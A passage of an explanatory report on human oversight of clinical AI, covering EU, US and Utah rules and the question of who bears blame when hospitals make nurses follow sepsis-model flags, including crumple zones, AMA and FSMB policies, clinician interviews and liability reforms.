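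Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state labour federation, welcomed the new laws but said there was still work to do on AI in healthcare and human oversight (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

### Europe's rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, stop the system, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

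Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing high-risk AI at work.

These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses that the Act lists individually, including the triage of emergency patients. The second is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A sepsis model that an outside body must certify as a device would normally come under the later date. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to the device rules that would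 stop many of the Act's duties from applying to devices directly, so hospitals should check the rules again before 2028.

Under Article 26, a hospital could assign oversight of the sepsis flag to the physician on call instead of the bedside nurse, and operate at level 5. If it assigns oversight to the nurse, it must give her real authority, and requiring her to get permission to stop the protocol would conflict with that. Assigning it to the physician is also doubtful if the physician cannot respond before the fluid has been given.

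The Act has no general protection for staff who override AI recommendations. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Like the Californian complaint law, it protects reporting. An employee disciplined for overriding a recommendation would normally have to rely on national employment law.

### When a score becomes the decision

A ruling about credit scores may matter more than the AI Act where clinicians are, in practice, compelled to follow AI recommendations. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in the case of a person who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor assessment of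 their creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

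The ruling did not concern healthcare, but lawyers could argue that its reasoning extends to hospitals. Suppose nurses start the protocol after 98% of flags because managers question them when they don't. A patient could argue that the score had effectively decided his treatment, whatever the hospital's policy says about human judgment. If that argument succeeded, the hospital would have to meet one of the exceptions, which are stricter for health data, and provide safeguards.

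The hospital's best answer would be that its nurses examine each patient and follow most flags because most are right. SCHUFA and the lender were also separate companies, whereas a ward that runs its own model both produces the flags and acts on them. Article 22 gives rights to the patient, so a nurse could use it only indirectly, by warning her employer that pressure to follow flags might make the decision unlawful.

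### What the American federal rules cover

US federal device law also refers to clinicians' independence, but uses it to classify software. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software lets health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on those recommendations. Under the FDA's guidance, developers can meet this condition by explaining in plain language which patient data the software used, how its method works and how well it performed in testing.

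A program that reminds a physician of a guideline and shows the relevant passage can qualify. A sepsis alarm generally can't, for the reasons given earlier. The FDA previously expected software to offer a list of options. It relaxed the guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

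The test depends on what the developer intends, not on what a hospital later demands, so being able to review an exempt program's reasoning does not give a nurse the power to reject its advice. The exemption also gives developers a commercial reason to describe their products as supporting clinical judgment, so these descriptions are weak evidence of how much discretion staff have.

A federal anti-discrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through a "patient care decision support tool", which can be AI or a paper chart. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use such characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider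 regulation that covered gender identity. The remaining duties on decision tools were still in force at the end of that year, though the health department can amend them.

This rule protects patients and does not mention a clinician's right to override, but it gives hospitals a reason to allow overrides. If staff must follow a model that underestimates risk in Black patients, the hospital has made the biased result compulsory and can't point to a clinician who might have corrected it.

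### Utah lets AI act first

Utah has taken a different approach with prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state announced a twelve-month pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI questions patients about their health and can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances such as opioids. Under the launch terms, physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they were issued. After that, the AI could issue renewals without prior approval, and physicians would check them later. The AI had to refer doubtful cases to a human.

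The later stage is level 6, since the prescription stands unless someone intervenes. The argument for allowing this is that a clinician has already chosen the drug, and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets because no appointment is available can also be harmed. A pharmacist still dispenses the drug and can refuse. None of this applies to a sepsis protocol, because the diagnosis is new and the fluid can cause harm within hours.

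The early reviews could show whether physicians were correcting the AI often enough to justify keeping them in the process, but they would show less about rare errors. If a serious mistake occurs once in 1,000 renewals, there is about a 78% chance (0.999^250) that none will appear in the first 250. The later checks therefore matter even if the first stage goes perfectly.

California's AB 1979 would probably prevent a clinic there from letting AI renew prescriptions independently, as Utah's pilot does after its first stage, because the law reserves renewals for licensed professionals. But the ban names health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices, so a technology company that treated patients directly might argue that the ban did not apply to it. The company would then have to explain why it was not practising medicine without a licence, a problem Utah's pilot was set up to avoid.

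## Who should answer for harm when the hospital expects compliance?

Courts and legislatures decide who pays after an injury, but their answer may not be fair. Fairness is usually judged by whether a person had some control over the outcome and some awareness of the risk. Aristotle excused people who acted under force or in ignorance, and philosophers still commonly apply this test. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) built a similar test into a framework for AI that performs clinical tasks. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, under the framework, providers should assign accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

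Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have known better. A hospital that never tested its sepsis model cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't know how often the model was wrong. People can also have control without being present. The committee that wrote the protocol was not there at four in the morning, but it had decided months earlier what the nurse would have to do.

The hospital can be fully to blame for a reckless protocol and the nurse also fully to blame for ignoring a man who cannot breathe, because blame, unlike shares of the damages, does not have to add up to 100%.

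The table shows what each party should answer for in the asthma case, assuming the policy works in practice as written.

| Policy | Nurse | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Going to the bedside, and the decision she makes there | Choosing and testing the model, and giving staff time to judge its flags | The model's accuracy, and honest warnings about patients it misjudges |
| Comply-or-explain | The same, and giving her real reason | The same, and fixing alerts that nurses keep rejecting for good reasons | The same, and correcting faults that hospitals report |
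| Binding | Reporting what she sees and asking for release | The decision to treat, the exceptions it left out, and the wait for a physician | The same, and any claim that the model was reliable enough to bind staff |

Formal responsibility often doesn't fall on those who had the knowledge and power to prevent the harm. Under an advisory policy, managers who circulate lists of late antibiotics reduce the nurse's control over the decision, but it is still recorded as hers. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a hospital might collect nurses' reasons for overriding an alert and never fix it. If the next nurse follows the alert and harms her patient, the chart records her decision, even though the hospital knew enough to prevent the harm and had the power to do so. Under a binding rule, the committee chose the treatment, but the chart records the nurse who gave the fluid.

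### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 paper that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. The automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at that height.

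Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who draws liability away from others whose earlier choices contributed to the harm. They warn that AI companies create liability sinks when they simply add a clinician as the final check. They argue that in the UK, a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation is likely to bear all the liability, because patients are unlikely to win a product claim against the developer.

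In a project by Lawton and colleagues, NHS clinicians held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean. The researchers tested six arrangements, one without AI. Clinicians generally preferred the one that showed relevant facts and risk figures but made no recommendation. Lawton and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to use AI only for information until the UK reforms its product liability law.

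That advice would do little for the nurse in the asthma case, whose duty to act comes from the hospital's protocol, not the score. Hospitals would have to restrict their protocols as well as their software.

Neither idea shows how often people blame the wrong person. Elish drew on a few well-known accidents, and hardly any courts have ruled yet on a clinician's use of AI advice. The experiments with mock jurors offer some support, since participants who learned that an AI could not legally be at fault often blamed its user or the victim instead.

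### The professional who can refuse

The main objection to both ideas is that a nurse's licence gives her authority that other people lack, and in return she has to protect her patient, even from her employer. If "the hospital told me to" were a complete excuse, patients would lose the only check made by someone who can see them. Adam Hart could see the dialysis catheter, which the committee behind the Nevada protocol could not, and he refused to give the fluid. A nurse can also be answerable without paying damages, by explaining her decision honestly to people who are prepared to find it reasonable.

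A nurse who needs permission to override is a hard case for both sides. Suppose the protocol requires her to start the fluid within ten minutes of the flag unless a physician releases her. The flag appears at 4:00. She examines the patient, doubts that he has sepsis, and at 4:05 calls the physician, who is busy with another emergency. At 4:10 she starts the fluid. At 4:30 the patient begins to struggle for breath, and at 4:45 the physician calls back.

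The hospital should answer for most of what happened between 4:10 and 4:30, because it set the ten-minute limit and named no second physician to call. The nurse had some control until 4:10 and used it well. The objector holds her answerable after that because she could still have refused. But subordinates can always refuse if they accept the consequences, so by that standard they would be fully answerable for every order they followed. This nurse might have lost her job for refusing, and she had doubts but couldn't be certain, because a chest infection was still possible.

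By 4:30 she can see the harm, so she no longer needs to know anything about the model. If she lets the fluid run until 4:45, she is not excused by the protocol, even though it explains why she did so. She should stop the fluid and call the emergency team.

The answer changes again if the physician picks up at 4:05, refuses to release her, and doesn't ask about the man's heart. He has the authority to release her and could have learned about the heart by asking, so he should bear most of the blame.

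### What the professions expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians, lists human accountability among the six themes of its AI guidance (FSMB, 2024). The guidance's central rule, as quoted by JD Supra, is that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024) reports that this applies even if the hospital supplied the AI. Physicians must explain their reasoning whether they follow or reject a recommendation, and they violate their professional duties if they fail to apply human judgment to an output.

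Asking for a rationale whether physicians follow or override a recommendation avoids the bias of reviewing only overrides. The rule on harm is harder to defend because, as Payne and JD Supra describe it, it has no exception for a physician whose hospital blocks the override. One reason may be that medical boards can discipline physicians but generally not hospitals or software companies, so the guidance focuses on physicians. Each state board may adopt all, some or none of the guidance.

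Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA, objected that the guidance made physicians "solely liable", and he called for "shared liability". Glenn Cohen, one of the lawyers behind the eight liability scenarios described earlier, told Payne he was surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He thought hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly.

AMA policy H-480.939 puts liability on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) reprints the policy as it stood in spring 2026. If "a mandated use of AI systems prevents mitigation of risk and harm", then "the individual or entity issuing the mandate must be assigned all applicable liability". A companion policy adds that physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns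 about its quality and safety.

The clause on mandates applies only when the hospital also prevents staff from avoiding harm. A hospital that requires staff to run the sepsis model but lets them reject its flags does not meet that condition. A rule that makes the nurse start the fluid before a physician answers probably does. The word "all" is also questionable. If the developer had hidden a fault in the model, then under the control principle the developer would still bear much of the responsibility, however strict the hospital's rule was.

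The AMA added to its position several times in 2026:

- In June it adopted a policy that AI tools must be used "at the direction of the treating physician" and be subject to appropriate liability rules, as Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports.
- In late October it published a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that it targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's losses.
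- On 9 November its House of Delegates voted to seek laws protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. The policy also puts liability for a defective product on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

The older clause protects physicians who could not avoid harm because of a mandate, and the November policy protects those who refuse. A physician who freely follows wrong advice from a tool that is not defective gets the least help. That is reasonable under the control principle, since she had a choice, but even a good model is sometimes wrong without being defective.

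These policies mainly cover physicians. The AMA generally wants a "qualified human" to be able to override AI in medical decisions, and defines this as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A ward nurse doesn't qualify, although she may be the only clinician in the room.

Nursing's own rules also hold her to account. The American Nurses Association's 2015 code of ethics describes technology as an adjunct to a nurse's knowledge and skill, and says nurses remain accountable for their practice even when a system fails. In 2022 the association took a similar view of AI, describing it as an aid that does not replace a nurse's judgment. If a hospital gives its nurses a compulsory protocol and the kind of opaque flag that the association's 2026 panel criticised, it makes this standard very difficult to meet, but the nurses are still accountable under it.

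The AMA and the FSMB may be moving closer. They held a joint forum on accountability and published its proceedings in November 2026, as announced in *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026). An FSMB workgroup began drafting new recommendations for state boards in October, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

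### What clinicians expect

Clinicians disagree about whether a mandate shifts responsibility to the hospital. Huang and colleagues interviewed 30 physicians in India and 15 in Singapore, and most thought physicians were legally responsible because they made the final decision. Others, including a senior consultant in Singapore, thought the hospital should take responsibility if it made the tool mandatory. A senior resident thought responsibility depended on whether there was a hard stop, because without one clinicians can choose to follow or override the recommendation. But a consultant in India expected the physician to be liable "whatever system is used".

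Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals. A cardiologist expected to be questioned if he rejected the AI's advice and the patient did badly, but he also expected to bear the responsibility, as the professional, if the AI was wrong. An intensive care nurse said it was hard to challenge a doctor's order based on AI, because nurses "carry risk but not authority". Some participants had never used clinical AI and were describing what they expected.

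In 2022, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors from one health system and heard similar worries (*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). One psychiatrist thought the doctor would be at fault because the doctor is supposed to oversee the AI. A family doctor imagined talking to a patient whom the AI had flagged as a suicide risk, judging that the danger was not immediate, and then facing liability when the patient died.

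The British clinicians in Lawton and colleagues' project were the most certain that they would be liable. Asked who would be, several answered "Me". They worked for the NHS, which normally pays damages for its employees' negligence, so money was probably not their only concern. One asked whether to risk their licence to practise ("put my GMC registration on the line") for a model's statistics. The charitable foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which has an interest in moving liability to developers, funded the project, but clinicians interviewed elsewhere expressed similar views.

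These studies show how fear of blame could affect patients. Many of the Jordanian participants said that without clear rules they would keep to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended. The studies can't show how common any view is, because their samples are small and were not chosen to represent the profession. The AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that in its 2026 physician survey, clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory steps that would build trust in AI.

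### Making the party that gives the order pay

If liability fell on whoever required the use of a model, as the AMA proposes, a hospital would have good reason to test a model before making it binding. It would probably also add exceptions for patients with heart failure or on dialysis, and make sure that someone answered the phone at night.

A hospital could most easily escape this liability, however, by calling the flag optional while keeping the monthly lists. Courts would therefore have to consider what managers expected as well as what they wrote. Transferring all liability to the hospital could also make clinicians less careful, since a nurse who faces no consequences for obeying has less reason to look for the catheter. Leaving clinicians liable for harm that was obvious at the bedside could prevent this.

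### Hospital-wide liability

Under a broader reform, often called enterprise liability, the hospital would be liable for all negligent care provided there, whether the clinician was an employee or a contractor and whether the AI was advisory or binding. The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued for such a system in the 1990s. Patients would not have to identify who made the mistake, and the hospital could not reduce its liability by relabelling a binding rule as advice.

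The size of the hospital's share affects which safety measures it has a financial reason to buy. If a measure costs C a year, prevents injuries worth B, and the hospital pays a share s of the damages, it saves money only when

s × B > C

Suppose two measures would each prevent $400,000 of injuries a year. Adding exceptions to the sepsis protocol costs $20,000, so it pays for itself if the hospital bears more than 5% of the damages. Hiring a second night physician costs $300,000, so the hospital would have to bear more than 75%. Dividing liability among many parties can therefore give the hospital a financial reason to make cheap improvements but not expensive ones.

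A hospital that pays for every mistake will also want more control over its staff. If it believes the AI is usually right, it may discourage overrides more strongly. It could instead review AI-assisted care more closely. The resolution Gold submitted to an AMA section in April 2026 calls for regular physician-led meetings about all patients whose care involved AI recommendations, whether staff followed or rejected them.

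In the AMA's survey, 85% of physicians also wanted a part in decisions about adopting AI. In a 2024 policy described in HealthExec's *Medical staff must have a say in what AI is adopted*, the AMA called for "mutual accountability" between medical staff and the hospital's governing body. Under the control principle, physicians who help choose a bad model should share responsibility for that choice, even if the hospital pays the damages.

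NHS experience suggests that enterprise liability would not remove clinicians' fear of blame. Licensing boards and employers could still punish nurses, so enterprise liability would have to come with fair disciplinary rules.

Lawton and colleagues prefer a system they call "clinician responsibility plus", in which the clinician stays responsible but developers and deploying organisations share liability. That would give developers a stronger reason to fix faults that nurses cannot see. The EU has revised its product liability law to deal better with AI, but the revision does not apply in the UK.

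### Protection for good faith

Legal protection could cover clinicians who follow AI, those who override it, or both. Several Jordanian participants wanted protection for acting in good faith on validated AI outputs. The AMA's November policy instead protects physicians who decline AI advice. Protecting only one choice would encourage clinicians to take the legally safer option, even when they thought the other was better for the patient. Protecting both choices would leave them freer to act on their judgment.

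"Good faith" needs a demanding definition, because a nurse who closed the flag without leaving her chair may have been sincere. A better law would make her immune from damages and discipline, whichever way she decided, if she had examined the patient, considered the AI's output and recorded a brief reason. The FSMB expects something close to this of physicians.

If the law protected a clinician and also released the hospital that employs them, the injured patient would bear the loss. Legislators could prevent this by protecting the clinician while keeping the hospital liable. California's vetoed AB 2575 would have done part of this, but it would not have given clinicians immunity from malpractice claims.

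### Compensation without fault

New Zealand has compensated injured people without proof of fault since 1974, and Sweden has had a no-fault insurance scheme for patients since 1975. Neither scheme covers every bad outcome. New Zealand's requires that treatment caused the injury, while eligibility under Sweden's depends mostly on whether better care could have avoided it.

This would suit AI because the patient would not have to explain how a model made its mistake or prove that the nurse was careless. The man whose lungs filled with fluid would have a strong claim. If he had died of sepsis after a dismissed flag, his family would still have to show that earlier treatment would probably have saved him. A fund for AI injuries alone would lead to arguments about whether the software, the nurse or the disease caused the harm, so it would be simpler to cover all medical injuries.

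Clinicians could report errors more openly, since a report would no longer give the patient's lawyer grounds to sue. But a hospital that paid the fund the same contribution however many patients it injured would have less financial reason to improve its protocol. The fund could charge more to hospitals and developers with high rates of avoidable injury, although small hospitals have too few injuries a year to calculate a reliable rate. A separate body would still have to investigate dangerous practice, and it would need the power to question both the nurse who followed the protocol and the committee that wrote it.
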